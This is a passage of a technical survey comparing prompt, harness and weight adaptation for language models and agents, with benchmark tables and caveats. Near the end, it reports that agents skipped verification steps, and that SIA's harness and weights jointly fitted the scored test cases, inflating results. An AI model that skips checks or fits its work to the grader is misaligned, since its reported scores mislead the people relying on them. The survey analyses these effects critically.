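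The combined version first runs test-time training, then uses the new weights to store the examples as vectors and tunes those vectors. The table shows accuracy in percent, with training time per task in brackets.

| Method | 26 language tasks, GPT-2 | MMLU, Llama 3.2 3B | BIG-Bench Hard, Llama 3 8B | ARC, Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 35.6 | 41.2 | 50.4 | 13.3 |
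| Test-time training | 44.1 (342 s) | 43.6 (30 s) | 57.8 (14 s) | 23.8 (56 s) |
| Context Tuning | 44.2 (145 s) | 43.7 (9 s) | 57.9 (7 s) | 23.8 (26 s) |
| Both | 47.6 (372 s) | 44.1 (34 s) | 58.2 (17 s) | 25.8 (63 s) |

Context Tuning matches test-time training in at most half the time. Using both is better than either alone on all four benchmarks, but the lead over the better single method is large only on the one run with GPT-2, a model from 2019, where it is 3.4 points. It is 2.0 points on ARC and less than half a point on the other two, which is within one standard deviation across different sets of examples. Measured against an ordinary prompt with examples, the gain from using both is smaller than the sum of the separate gains on every benchmark, by between 2.0 points (MMLU) and 8.5 points (ARC), so the two methods mostly make the same improvements.

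Context Tuning also tolerates some wrong answers in its examples. On the language tasks and MMLU, it still did better than leaving the stored vectors unchanged when Lu and colleagues replaced up to 75% of the example answers with wrong ones.

### Fast-Slow Training

BetterTogether changes the weights once. In Fast-Slow Training, Tiwari and colleagues go back and forth throughout a long training run. They call the prompts "fast weights" because they can change quickly, and the model's real weights "slow weights". One cycle works as follows:

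1. Take the next six batches of training problems, usually 32 problems each.
2. Run GEPA on these problems with the current model and the prompts from the last cycle. GPT-5.2 reads the failed attempts and proposes edits. GEPA returns four or eight prompts that do well on different problems.
3. Have the model attempt each problem eight times, with the attempts divided equally among the prompts.
4. Compare each attempt's reward with the average of all eight, and update the weights by reinforcement learning. Do this for all six batches, then start the next cycle.

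For example, suppose there are four prompts with two attempts each, and the rewards are 1 and 1 under prompt A, 1 and 0 under B, and all 0 under C and D. The mean across all eight attempts is 0.375. Every reward differs from this mean, so every attempt affects the weights. If the method compared attempts only with others under the same prompt, only the two attempts under B would affect the weights, because the two rewards under each of the other prompts are equal. On CodeIO, where the model predicts the output of a Python function, using one average across all prompts gave 40.7% accuracy, and using a separate average for each prompt gave 39.3%. On HoVer-hard, the harder version of the fact-checking task, separate averages did slightly better.

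A set of prompts can also help when reinforcement learning alone finds no reward. In one test, the model had to find a path through a graph with 25 branches at the start, only one of which led to the goal. On a sample of 50 problems, it failed all 16 attempts at each. With reinforcement learning alone, the reward stayed near zero for about 250 steps. With Fast-Slow Training, it began to rise after about 50 steps, because GEPA could identify where each path went wrong and write advice that produced the first successes.

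The main experiments used models with 8 billion weights. Tiwari and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the accuracy during each run and report the level at which it flattens out:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the amount of training, R₀ the starting accuracy, C_mid the midpoint of the rise, B its steepness and A the training method's ceiling. A is different from J*, the capability ceiling of a frozen model.

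| Task | Ceiling with reinforcement learning alone (%) | Ceiling with Fast-Slow Training (%) | Reduction in steps to reach the best score of reinforcement learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIO | 43.0 | 47.4 | 3.0 times |
| Mathematics (Polaris) | 46.4 | 49.2 | 1.4 times |
| HoVer-hard | 17.3 | 25.0 | 3.0 times |

The fitted ceilings are imprecise. On HoVer-hard, the best saved version from reinforcement learning alone scored 19.7%, above the method's fitted ceiling of 17.3%. The best version from Fast-Slow Training scored 22.9%, so the measured lead was 3.2 points, not 7.7. On CodeIO, the lead after 1,100 steps was 2.3 points.

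The step counts also exclude the attempts that GEPA makes, which add 18% to 48% to the attempts in each step. Even with these included, Fast-Slow Training matched reinforcement learning with about half as many attempts on CodeIO and HoVer-hard, and 16% fewer on mathematics. Each step on CodeIO took twice as long, so training with a third as many steps took about two-thirds of the time.

### What alternation adds

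Tiwari and colleagues also tested the weights and prompts from HoVer-hard in different pairings, which shows where the gain comes from.

| Weights | Prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Evolved during Fast-Slow Training | 10.6 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Original | 16.4 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Optimised after training | 19.3 |
| Fast-Slow Training | Original | 11.6 |
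| Fast-Slow Training | Optimised for the original model | 17.9 |
| Fast-Slow Training | Evolved during Fast-Slow Training | 21.2 |

The original model with its original prompt scored 2.6% in a related test. If the weights-only score comes from separately trained weights, the interaction term is 21.2 − 10.6 − 16.4 + 2.6 = −3.2 points. If it comes from the Fast-Slow Training weights, the term is +1.6 points. These results are compatible because training the prompt and weights together makes them depend on each other, but their joint gain is still less than the sum of the gains from each method alone.

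An operator has to deploy the optimised prompt and weights together. On CodeIO, the jointly trained weights scored 43.1% with their prompt but 25.1% without it, below the 38.1% from reinforcement learning alone. In mathematics, however, nearly all the gain came from the weights. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the starting model, which was worse at following instructions.

Optimising the prompt first and then training under it brought almost no lasting benefit. The final scores were 41.5% on CodeIO and 19.3% on HoVer-hard, compared with 41.4% and 19.7% for reinforcement learning alone. On HoVer-hard, giving GEPA as large a budget as it has in a full Fast-Slow run made no difference. Through reinforcement learning, the model apparently learned in time what the fixed prompt had supplied at the start. Optimising the prompt after training came within 2 points of Fast-Slow Training on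 HoVer-hard, a difference of about four test problems.

GPT-5.2 may have contributed knowledge that the smaller model lacked, which complicates the comparison with reinforcement learning alone. If GPT-5.2 also wrote the prompts for the one-pass orders, that knowledge can't explain why alternation did better than those orders.

### Drift and later learning

If prompts hold part of what the model learns, the weights should need to change less. Tiwari and colleagues measured drift as the KL divergence between the trained model's predictions and the original model's. At equal reward, drift was up to 70% lower with Fast-Slow Training than with reinforcement learning alone, although there was no such reduction on Polaris mathematics. In a test without a verifier, GPT-4o-mini scored answers to medical questions against a rubric. OLMo-3-7B reached 77.9% with a drift of 0.059 using Fast-Slow Training,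 and 74.6% with a drift of 0.071 using reinforcement learning alone.

In the medical test, Tiwari and colleagues measured drift without the evolved prompts. This would miss any learning that appears only when those prompts are present, and the 25.1% on CodeIO suggests there may be some. That dependence on the prompts may still be an advantage for other tasks, since their prompts are different.

Less drift might also leave a model better able to learn later tasks. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, one model could not learn HoVer-hard. After Fast-Slow Training on mathematics instead, it did nearly as well on HoVer-hard as a model with no earlier training. When the first stage was on physics, the model reached 24.2% after Fast-Slow Training and 19.9% after reinforcement learning.

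In a longer test, one model trained on HoVer, CodeIO and physics in turn, with 200 steps for each. Reinforcement learning alone stalled on the second task and finished with 20.4% on CodeIO, while Fast-Slow Training finished with 40.6%. Tiwari and colleagues tried three ways of improving the reinforcement learning:

- With a fifth of each batch taken from earlier tasks, the model finished with 19.1%.
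- With a penalty for drifting from the original model, it finished with 20.2%.
- With one prompt optimisation at the start of each task, it finished with 34.2%.

The last variant recovers about two-thirds of the gap, but it requires knowing when the task changes, which Fast-Slow Training does not. Forgetting can't explain the differences, because every method still scored 44% to 46% on HoVer. The penalty's failure also suggests that drift isn't the main cause, though a stronger penalty might have worked. A simpler explanation is that a good prompt helps the model earn its first rewards on a new task, as it did in the graph test.

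With the tasks in reverse order, Fast-Slow Training had a higher average than reinforcement learning alone (53.1% compared with 48.8%) but did worse on HoVer, the last task (45.6% compared with 49.0%).

### Searching the harness between weight updates

A prompt is only part of the harness. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *WHALE*, alternate between training the weights and rewriting the harness code. Each cycle has two phases:

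1. The model attempts each training task eight times with the current harness. It then trains on its own successful attempts with the ordinary next-token loss. The phase covers 0.6 of the training set.
2. Claude Opus 4.7 reads the earlier harnesses, their scores and their logs, and writes three new versions. A program tests each version once on 256 training tasks. After six rounds, the harness with the best score goes into the next cycle.

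The second phase takes 4,608 attempts, whereas the first takes about 91,000 when the task is answering questions by searching Wikipedia. These figures don't include the work done by Claude.

One question in that domain is where Octavie Coudreau's husband was born. The initial harness returns one short passage per search and ends the conversation after two turns. The model used its first turn to find the husband's name and its second to search for his birthplace, leaving no turn to answer. The harness that WHALE found allows four turns, lists the articles already retrieved, and prompts the model to look for something new. With the new harness and weights, the model answered correctly in all eight attempts, compared with none before.

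The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen3.5 models with 2 billion weights (4 billion for chess). In the third row, the search could edit only the prompts.

| What changes | Wikipedia questions | Competition mathematics | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness only | 38.3 | 0.4 | 19.8 |
| Weights only | 38.3 | 15.4 | 22.2 |
| Prompts and weights | 35.3 | 17.9 | 25.7 |
| Harness and weights (WHALE) | 48.3 | 24.8 | 29.8 |

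WHALE scores 4.15 to 13.00 points higher than the prompt-only version and about 8 to 10 points higher than the better single method. Kim and colleagues call the prompt-only version Fast-Slow Training, but it replaces reinforcement learning and GEPA with WHALE's own training and search, so it doesn't directly test Tiwari and colleagues' method. On Wikipedia questions, the prompt-only version did worse than changing the weights alone.

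The 13-point lead is also partly due to a poor starting harness, which allowed only one short passage. An engineer would probably have allowed more from the start, and the prompt-only version could not change that limit. Searching for a better harness, without any training, raised the share of conversations in which the model found a document containing the answer, from 26.9% to 60.6%.

On mathematics, the harness became useful only after some weight training. The original model hit its length limit in 96% of its attempts, so it almost never gave a final answer. The harness search tried shorter responses and a step to recover the answer, but after 46,080 attempts the share of responses with a readable answer had risen only from 0% to 0.6%. After the first short phase of weight training, a search with a tenth as many attempts raised that share from 0.8% to 4.4%. The original model gave no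 readable answers, so its accuracy must have been 0%. The interaction term is therefore 24.8 − 0.4 − 15.4 + 0 = +9.0 points. This is one of the clearest cases of two changes reinforcing each other, although it rests on only 60 problems and a generous method of choosing the scores.

### Best scores on the test set

WHALE's algorithm returns the weights and harness with the best accuracy on the test set. The main results are the best test score at any point in each run. Someone deploying a model can't choose weights and a harness this way without knowing the answers to the tasks the model will face.

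The mathematics test has 60 problems with eight attempts at each, or 480 attempts. Random variation across those attempts gives a score near 25% a standard error of up to 2 points. If a run saved twenty equally good versions, the highest-scoring one would appear better than it really was by up to 3.7 points on average. The Wikipedia test has 5,600 attempts, so its standard error is about a third as large.

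The comparison uses every method's best test score, which makes it fairer. WHALE's lead of 9.4 points over weights alone on mathematics is too large to come from this selection alone. But its lead over the prompt-only version is about four problems, and small differences between schedules are uncertain. Selecting results on a separate validation set would have avoided this problem.

Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *JoMoHa*, did use separate validation tasks when they ran WHALE as a baseline for their own method. With Qwen3.5-9B, WHALE reached 80.5% on the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld, while reinforcement learning on the weights alone reached 89.5%. WHALE trained on successful attempts instead of using reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of alternation, but it shows that a better way of training the weights can matter more than adding a second kind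 of change.

### The length of each phase

Alternating can beat finishing one component before starting the other because the best setting for each depends on the other. Suppose a weight w and a harness setting c both start at 0, and the loss is

L = 4(w − c)² + (w − 1)² + (c − 1)²

The first term penalises mismatch between w and c. The best solution is w = c = 1, with a loss of 0. If c stays at 0, the best w is only 0.2, because a larger w would increase the mismatch. With w fixed at 0.2, the best c is 0.36. Optimising each once lowers the loss from 2 to 1.15, and running either phase longer wouldn't help. A second pass lowers the loss to 0.47, and further passes bring it towards 0. With a fixed budget, shorter phases allow more passes.

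In real training, a long phase can also fit the model so closely to its current harness that it works badly with the next one. Kim and colleagues compared several schedules, and the table gives the best test accuracy in percent.

| Training per cycle | Search rounds per cycle | Wikipedia questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the training first | All the search afterwards | 43.0 | 15.6 |
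| 1.0 pass | 10 | 45.9 | 24.8 |
| 0.6 pass | 6 | 48.3 | 24.8 |
| 0.6 pass | 2 | 48.8 | 17.9 |
| 0.2 pass | 6 | 50.1 | 28.3 |
| 0.2 pass | 2 | 46.6 | 16.7 |

On mathematics, a full harness search after all the training scored only 0.2 points higher than training alone. The harness kept improving on the 256 tasks used for the search, but the improvement didn't carry over to the test. The schedule with 0.6 of a pass and six rounds needed 49% as many attempts to surpass this result, and 29% as many on Wikipedia questions.

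The same effect was milder in Fast-Slow Training. When Tiwari and colleagues increased the number of weight updates between prompt optimisations from 6 to 48, accuracy fell from 42.8% to 39.9% on CodeIO and from 22.9% to 20.4% on HoVer-hard. The share of attempts used to optimise prompts also fell, from 42% to 6%, so an operator with little compute might accept the lower accuracy. Bo and colleagues likewise found that MetaTuner did worse when training used an older version of the prompt writer for longer, especially with a smaller model.

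Long phases can even destroy earlier gains. Wu and colleagues alternated between training a model on ALFWorld and training a second model to write its harness. Success rose from 83.0% to 90.5% after the first stage, then fell to 78.5%, 48.5% and 31.5%. To find the cause, they took the harness from the second stage and tested it with the weights from the second and third stages:

| Weights | No added harness (%) | Second-stage harness (%) |
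|---|---|---|
| Second stage | 82.5 | 78.5 |
| Third stage | 48.0 | 31.0 |

With the harness fixed, success fell by 47.5 points. A drop of 34.5 points remained when the harness was removed, so that part was a loss of ability in the model. The other 13 points came from a worse fit between the model and the harness. In one task, the model had to clean a sponge and put it on a cart. The harness checked the wrong place for the last action, so it did not register that the sponge was already clean and kept prompting the model to clean it. The second-stage model still finished in 14 turns. The third-stage model also took 14 turns without the harness, but with it, the model went back and forth until it reached the 50-turn limit.

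Such problems can still occur when both parts are updated at the same time. When Wu and colleagues trained the model and the harness writer together on the outcome of each task, the success rate was 88.5%, slightly below the 89.5% from training the model's weights alone. It rose to 97.0% when they also coordinated the two, for example by giving less weight to attempts that had become unlikely under the other part's current behaviour, and by updating the model three times for every two updates of the harness writer.

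Phases can also be too short. If a harness solves 20% of WHALE's 256 search tasks, its score has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so a lucky candidate can easily beat a better one. More rounds allow more time to find an improvement large enough to stand out, but they don't reduce this error because each candidate still gets one attempt per task. The mathematics run with 0.2 of a pass and two rounds became unstable, and Kim and colleagues stopped it.

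Kim and colleagues also tested a rule for switching between weight training and harness search based only on training scores. Weight training continues for at least 0.2 of a pass and stops when the average reward has not improved over the last 0.2 of a pass. Harness search runs for at least six rounds and stops after two rounds without a new best score. The rule reached 52.8% on Wikipedia questions, above every fixed schedule, and 26.5% on mathematics, below the best fixed schedule. It needs no test answers, but Kim and colleagues still picked the reported scores from the best point on the test set.

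## Combining both over a stream of agent tasks

A deployed agent receives its tasks one at a time, without a training set. Each task counts towards its performance and also gives it experience for later tasks. In a November 2026 paper, Mirtaheri and colleagues compared context adaptation, weight updates and combinations of the two under these conditions, using the same model and tasks throughout.

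### The experiment

The agent used Qwen3.5-9B with its long reasoning mode turned off. It worked in four environments:

- xarray, a Python library, with 22 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified
- AppWorld's simulated apps, with 21 tasks that mainly involve the file system
- ScienceWorld, a laboratory simulated in text, with 22 tasks of measuring a temperature or a melting point
- a financial database, with 44 faulty queries from the benchmark BIRD-Critic

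For each task, the agent first makes 16 attempts in parallel, all with the same context and weights. The share that succeeds is its score for the task. The agent then learns from these attempts and makes 16 more, which give it further experience but don't affect the score.

Mirtaheri and colleagues crossed five context settings with frozen weights, GRPO and self-distillation (SDPO). In one context setting, the agent sees no past attempts. In the other four, it replays past attempts under a policy that pairs an admission rule with a rule for a full context. The admission rule is either All, which includes failures, or Successful, which excludes them. When the context is full, FIFO drops the oldest attempts, while Prefix stops adding new ones. The researchers ran each of the 15 combinations in every environment with five random task orders, for a total of 300 runs.

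### Both together, and the sum of the parts

The table gives average success rates in percent. "Context" means the policy Prefix with Successful, which had the highest average of the four policies both with frozen weights and with GRPO.

| What changes | xarray | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | Financial database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Weights (SDPO) | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
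| Weights (GRPO) | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |
| Interaction of context and GRPO | −4.2 | −7.3 | −11.3 | −1.0 | −6.0 |

Replaying past attempts raised the average from 28.8% to 49.4%, and GRPO alone raised it to 37.0%. Using both gave 51.6%, the best average of all 15 combinations but only 2.2 points above replaying past attempts alone. If the two gains had added up, the average would have been 57.6%, so the interaction term is −6.0 points. Context and GRPO complement each other, but much of what GRPO teaches the agent is also available from its past attempts.

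The evidence that the two methods' gains overlap is stronger than the evidence that adding GRPO helps. The interaction was negative in every task order, ranging from −4.4 to −9.1 points. Adding GRPO raised the average in four of the five orders, and the standard error of its gain is about 1.3 points when runs with and without GRPO are paired by task order. All five orders contain the same tasks, so this standard error doesn't measure how much the gain would vary on new tasks.

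Picking the best policy after seeing the scores can exaggerate a result. The effect on the averages is probably small here, because any four of the five orders would have led to the same choice. The effect matters more within a single environment. On xarray, FIFO with All scored 39.4% with frozen weights, above the 37.6% for context and GRPO in the table, and the best combination reached 39.9%.

GRPO added between 1.1 and 6.3 points under the four policies. It helped most with Prefix and All, raising the average from 43.5% to 49.8% and improving results in all 20 pairings of environment and task order. But an agent with frozen weights reached 49.4% when it stored only successful attempts. Changing the storage rule requires no training, so it makes sense to try that first.

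On AppWorld, context and GRPO together scored 74.5%, below the 78.2% for context alone. The combination did worse in four of the five task orders but 11.6 points better in the other, so it isn't clear that GRPO does harm there, but there is no sign of a benefit. This may be because the tasks come from seven templates with three variants each, so a stored success can show nearly the whole solution to a later task. Past attempts helped least on the financial database, where GRPO alone did slightly better. That stream is twice as long as the others, which gives the adapter twice as many updates.

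### Fewer lookups and skipped checks

With past attempts in its context, the agent searched the xarray code less, looked around the laboratory less, and almost stopped reading AppWorld's documentation. Even its successful attempts became shorter. Apparently, its old attempts contained information it would otherwise have looked up. But it also skipped steps that old attempts can't replace. On the financial database, it increasingly submitted a corrected query without running any query first, and more of its submissions were wrong.

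In one AppWorld task, the agent must read last month's electricity bill and request an equal share from each roommate, counting the payer in the split. The bill is $119 and there are three roommates, so each share is a quarter of the bill, or $29.75. The table shows how many of 16 attempts passed and what happened in the first one.

| Agent | Passed | First attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 6 | Found one roommate and requested $59.50 |
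| Past attempts | 10 | Requested $31.25 from each of three roommates and submitted at once |
| Past attempts and GRPO | 16 | Worked out $29.75, sent three requests, read them back and submitted |
| Past attempts and SDPO | 0 | Requested $29.75 each from siblings instead of roommates |

The unadapted agent took 36 turns, the agent with past attempts took 8, and the agent with both past attempts and GRPO took 12. The wrong amount, $31.25, is a quarter of $125. The agent may have copied a figure from a stored attempt at a similar task, but Mirtaheri and colleagues don't trace where it came from.

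With GRPO, the agent still made few lookups in all four environments, but it checked its work more often by repeating a test after editing code, reading back data it had changed, inspecting a substance while heating it, or running a query before submitting. On the database, querying fell at first but recovered later in the stream.

A calculation shows how rewards could produce this. Suppose that, with past attempts in context, 6 of 16 attempts include a check and all pass, while 4 of the 10 without a check pass. The mean reward is 0.625, so each success has an advantage of +0.375 and each failure −0.625. The advantages sum to 6 × 0.375 = +2.25 for attempts with a check and 4 × 0.375 − 6 × 0.625 = −2.25 for those without. The update therefore makes checking more probable, although no one has told the agent to check. It doesn't discourage shortcuts that don't affect the reward, such as not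 rereading familiar documentation.

However, the traces don't prove that the extra checks caused the extra successes. In the bill task, only 7 of the 16 successful attempts with GRPO read data back after their last change, and in the one shown in the table, the amount was already right before the check. In a database task from the same order, the agent with past attempts and GRPO ran a query in all 16 attempts and passed twice, while the agent with past attempts and SDPO never ran one and passed six times. In the traced GRPO attempt, the query returned a plausible total even though the agent had forgotten to handle tied timestamps, so the check didn't reveal the mistake. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest forcing or forbidding checks to measure their effect.

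The bill example and most of the analysis of combined agents also use Prefix with All, the policy under which GRPO helped most, raising the AppWorld score from 62.6% to 69.4%. The paper doesn't show whether GRPO restored checks on AppWorld with Prefix and Successful, where the score fell.

### Why self-distillation did less well

SDPO alone lowered the average slightly because it did badly on AppWorld. Combining it with past attempts changed the average by −1.4 to +1.1 points, depending on the policy. SDPO increased checking less than GRPO did on xarray, and hardly at all on AppWorld.

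Mirtaheri and colleagues suspect that the teacher in SDPO has the same weakness as an agent with past attempts in its context. Suppose the agent learns in one attempt that a column is called date_issued, and the attempt passes. The teacher reads this attempt before assessing another one, in which the agent is about to look up the column's name. Since the teacher already has the name, it predicts the final query at this point, so the update makes the lookup less probable. But on the next task, the agent needs a different column and isn't given its name. GRPO has no such teacher and raises the probability of successful attempts as the agent made them, including their lookups.

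The results fit this hypothesis, particularly on the database, where SDPO alone reduced querying without improving success. But the training budgets also differed. SDPO got 48 graded attempts per task and took three gradient steps, while GRPO got 32 attempts and took eight. The extra attempts also gave the SDPO agents more to store under the All rule. The experiment therefore compares two complete training setups, and SDPO might do better with more steps.

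### Removing the memory or the adapter

Mirtaheri and colleagues tested whether an agent with both a memory of stored attempts and an adapter could do without one of them. They took the finished agents from one task order, for two policies combined with GRPO, and ran each on its own environment's tasks with both parts, with only the adapter, and with only the memory. Agents did best with both in all eight comparisons. On xarray with Prefix and All, the agent solved 43.8% of tasks with both, 32.1% with the adapter alone and 23.6% with the memory alone. On AppWorld, the memory alone kept most of the performance, while the adapter alone did worse than the unadapted model.

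The agents had already practised these tasks, so the scores partly reflect memorisation, but they suggest that the two parts had come to depend on each other. With the unadapted score of 13.4% from the main experiment, the interaction on xarray is 43.8 − 32.1 − 23.6 + 13.4 = +1.5. It is −5.3 for agents that adapted separately by context, by GRPO or by both, with the same policy and order. An agent with only past attempts or only an adapter learns to get the most out of what it has, whereas the parts of a combined agent developed together. Tiwari and colleagues saw a similar dependence on CodeIO, where jointly trained weights did badly without their prompt.

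This dependence makes it risky to delete memories after training. *ENGRAM* removes a skill's records from memory only if the trained model without them does about as well as the original model with them, and also exceeds a minimum score. On xarray, the adapter alone scores 32.1% and the memory alone scores 23.6%, so the adapter would easily pass the first test. But the agent does better with both, and deleting the memory would lower its score by 11.7 points.

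Moving a finished agent to another environment had mixed results. Stored attempts from any of the other three environments improved success on xarray and reduced it on AppWorld. Even records of measuring temperatures helped with xarray's Python bugs, possibly because any finished attempt shows the agent how to wrap up and submit, and unadapted agents often run out of turns on xarray. The adapters alone didn't transfer consistently.

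Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, separated an agent's parts in a similar way but tested it on new tasks. The agent plans trips with a search tool for flights, hotels and sights, and a program scores each plan. A language model first improved the harness over several rounds on 48 development tasks. The researchers then trained LoRA adapters on the best attempts made with the improved harness. The table gives average scores out of 100 on 72 other tasks, with the better of two adapters for each model.

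| Model | Neither | Harness | Adapter | Both | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 16.4 | 29.7 | 29.0 | 37.9 | −4.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.3 | 44.2 | 45.4 | 44.9 | −12.4 |

The smaller model benefited from having both the new harness and the adapter, while the larger one did as well with the adapter alone. The benefits should overlap somewhat because the adapter learned from attempts made with the new harness. Training the weights can't replace every harness improvement, though. On WebArena-Lite, a set of website tasks, the harness helped by showing the model two pages of its history instead of one, and an adapter trained on those attempts brought no further improvement. These agents trained on a fixed development set, so the results don't show how the harness and adapter would interact over a stream of tasks.

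### Short streams and many attempts

The main results of Mirtaheri and colleagues come from one model and streams of at most 44 tasks. In two other environments, one with 32 bug reports for the library scikit-learn and one with 64 queries to a toxicology database, combining context and GRPO again did best, beating context alone by 6.4 and 4.3 points. Each of these tests used only one task order. Both gains are larger than the average gain in the main experiment, which is a little encouraging for longer streams.

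Memory filled up quickly in some environments. On xarray with Prefix and All, the agent stopped adding attempts to its memory after about four tasks, so its context stayed fixed for the rest. From the sixth task on, agents with GRPO solved 43.5% and those with frozen weights 39.2%. Weight updates may therefore let agents keep learning when the context is full. But part of the lead could come from updates made before that point, and nobody ran a control that stopped the updates when the context filled up.

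Even the agents with frozen weights made 32 graded attempts at every task, and a benchmark can reset its database or file system after each attempt. To do the same, a company would need a realistic copy of its systems and a reliable grader, because it can't send 32 versions of a real payment request to find out which is right. The comparison also doesn't equalise computing time. *Navigating the Cost-Performance Pareto Frontier of Test-Time LLM Agent Adaptation* measures computing time for context, memory and reinforcement learning. It finds that adaptation helps most when a task needs better reasoning with knowledge the model already has, and helps little when the agent has to learn new facts.

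### Agents that write skills and then absorb them

Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning While Acting*, use text only as a temporary aid to training. Their agent, LifeSkill, works through a stream in small batches. For each task it fails, it does the following:

1. A second copy of the model reads the failed attempt and writes several candidate skills, which are short pieces of advice.
2. The agent retries the task a few times with each skill in its context, and a program checks the results.
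3. Reinforcement learning trains the second copy to write skills that lead to more successes.
4. The agent trains on the successful retries with the skill removed from the input, so that it learns to act that way without the advice.

One skill that helped with a database task was translating "exceeds" and "fewer than" into strict inequalities. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama 3.1 8B on LifelongAgentBench.

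| Method | Database | Operating system | Knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 16 | 44 | 27 |
| Past examples with voting | 63 | 49 | 36 |
| Training on successful attempts | 70 | 51 | 35 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 64 | 53 | 28 |
| LifeSkill without step 4 | 79 | 60 | – |
| LifeSkill | 82 | 64 | 32 |

LifeSkill averages 59%, 7 points above the best training method and 10 above the best context method, but it scores lower than both on the knowledge graph tasks. Mao and colleagues suggest that because these tasks are longer, the agent has too few successes to learn from.

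Most of the gain came from the skill-guided retries. Step 4, the only one that changes the agent's own weights, added 3 and 4 points, while results varied by about 5 points between task orders. The number of retries mattered far more, with accuracy on the database rising from 25% with one skill and one retry to 82% with four skills and four retries of each. The reported accuracy seems to include tasks that the agent solved on a retry, unlike the scores of Mirtaheri and colleagues, which include only attempts made before any feedback on the task.

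A later test gives better evidence that the weights learned something. When the finished agent repeated earlier database tasks, it solved 71%, compared with 60% after reinforcement learning alone. But part of what it learned may be specific to Llama's weaknesses. Qwen2.5-7B solved 74% of the database tasks without any adaptation and 83% with LifeSkill.

*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps skills in the context and updates the weights more slowly. After failures, a language model writes new skills, which the agent can use at once. Reinforcement learning runs only when the user is asleep, away from the keyboard or in a meeting. Whenever the skills change, the system discards the attempts it saved for training, because a new skill may already prevent the mistakes in them.

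Their test simulates 30 workdays of editing files and answering questions. Kimi-K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 21.4% unadapted, 28.3% with skills, and 40.6% with skills and weight updates. The share of file tasks it completed without error stayed at 2.0% with skills alone and rose to 16.5% with both. In one such task, the skills specified which time format to use, but the model left out a required field until its weights changed. Xia and colleagues didn't test weight updates without skills, so these results can't show whether the combination beats weight updates alone.

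### Choosing between the harness and the weights

In *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the agent's record after each run and decides whether to rewrite the harness or start a round of reinforcement learning on gpt-oss-120b. If it chooses training, it also picks the algorithm. In all three experiments, Claude improved the harness until progress stalled and then switched to updating the weights.

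| Task | First harness | Improved harness | Improved harness and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the charge in Chinese criminal cases, accuracy | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| TriMul program on an H100 chip, microseconds | about 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 |
| Removing noise from RNA data, score from 0 to 1 | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Each experiment optimises a single benchmark, so SIA doesn't test whether lessons carry over from task to task. It also has no version that changes only the weights. For the TriMul program, TTT-Discover is a close substitute, since it trained the same model with a similar objective and produced a program that runs in 1,161 microseconds. SIA's program is 12% faster than that, whereas SIA reports a twelvefold improvement over its improved harness alone. That harness was a weak baseline, because its program took more than twice as long as the best of 25,600 independent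 attempts by the same untrained model, although SIA probably made far fewer attempts.

The reported gains also differ between versions of the work. *SIA-W*, a conference abstract about what appears to be the same system, reports that weight updates cut the running time by 19%, compared with 92% in the table. On the legal task, it reports a gain of 16 points instead of 20.

Hebbar and colleagues argue that weight updates supply knowledge that no harness can. Their RNA result is weak evidence for this. The decisive change was two lines of code that round the estimates to whole numbers and remove negative ones. Claude never produced these lines while rewriting the harness, but the harness could easily have included them.

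They also warn that both kinds of change optimise the same score. The harness search finds code that exploits the current model's habits, and the weights then adapt to that code, so the pair can score well but fail when either one changes. The legal task shows how this can inflate a result. The model wrote classification programs, and according to the paper's description of the training, the reward came from running them on the test cases. The 70.1% therefore partly measures how well the system fitted those 913 cases, and its accuracy on new ones could be lower.
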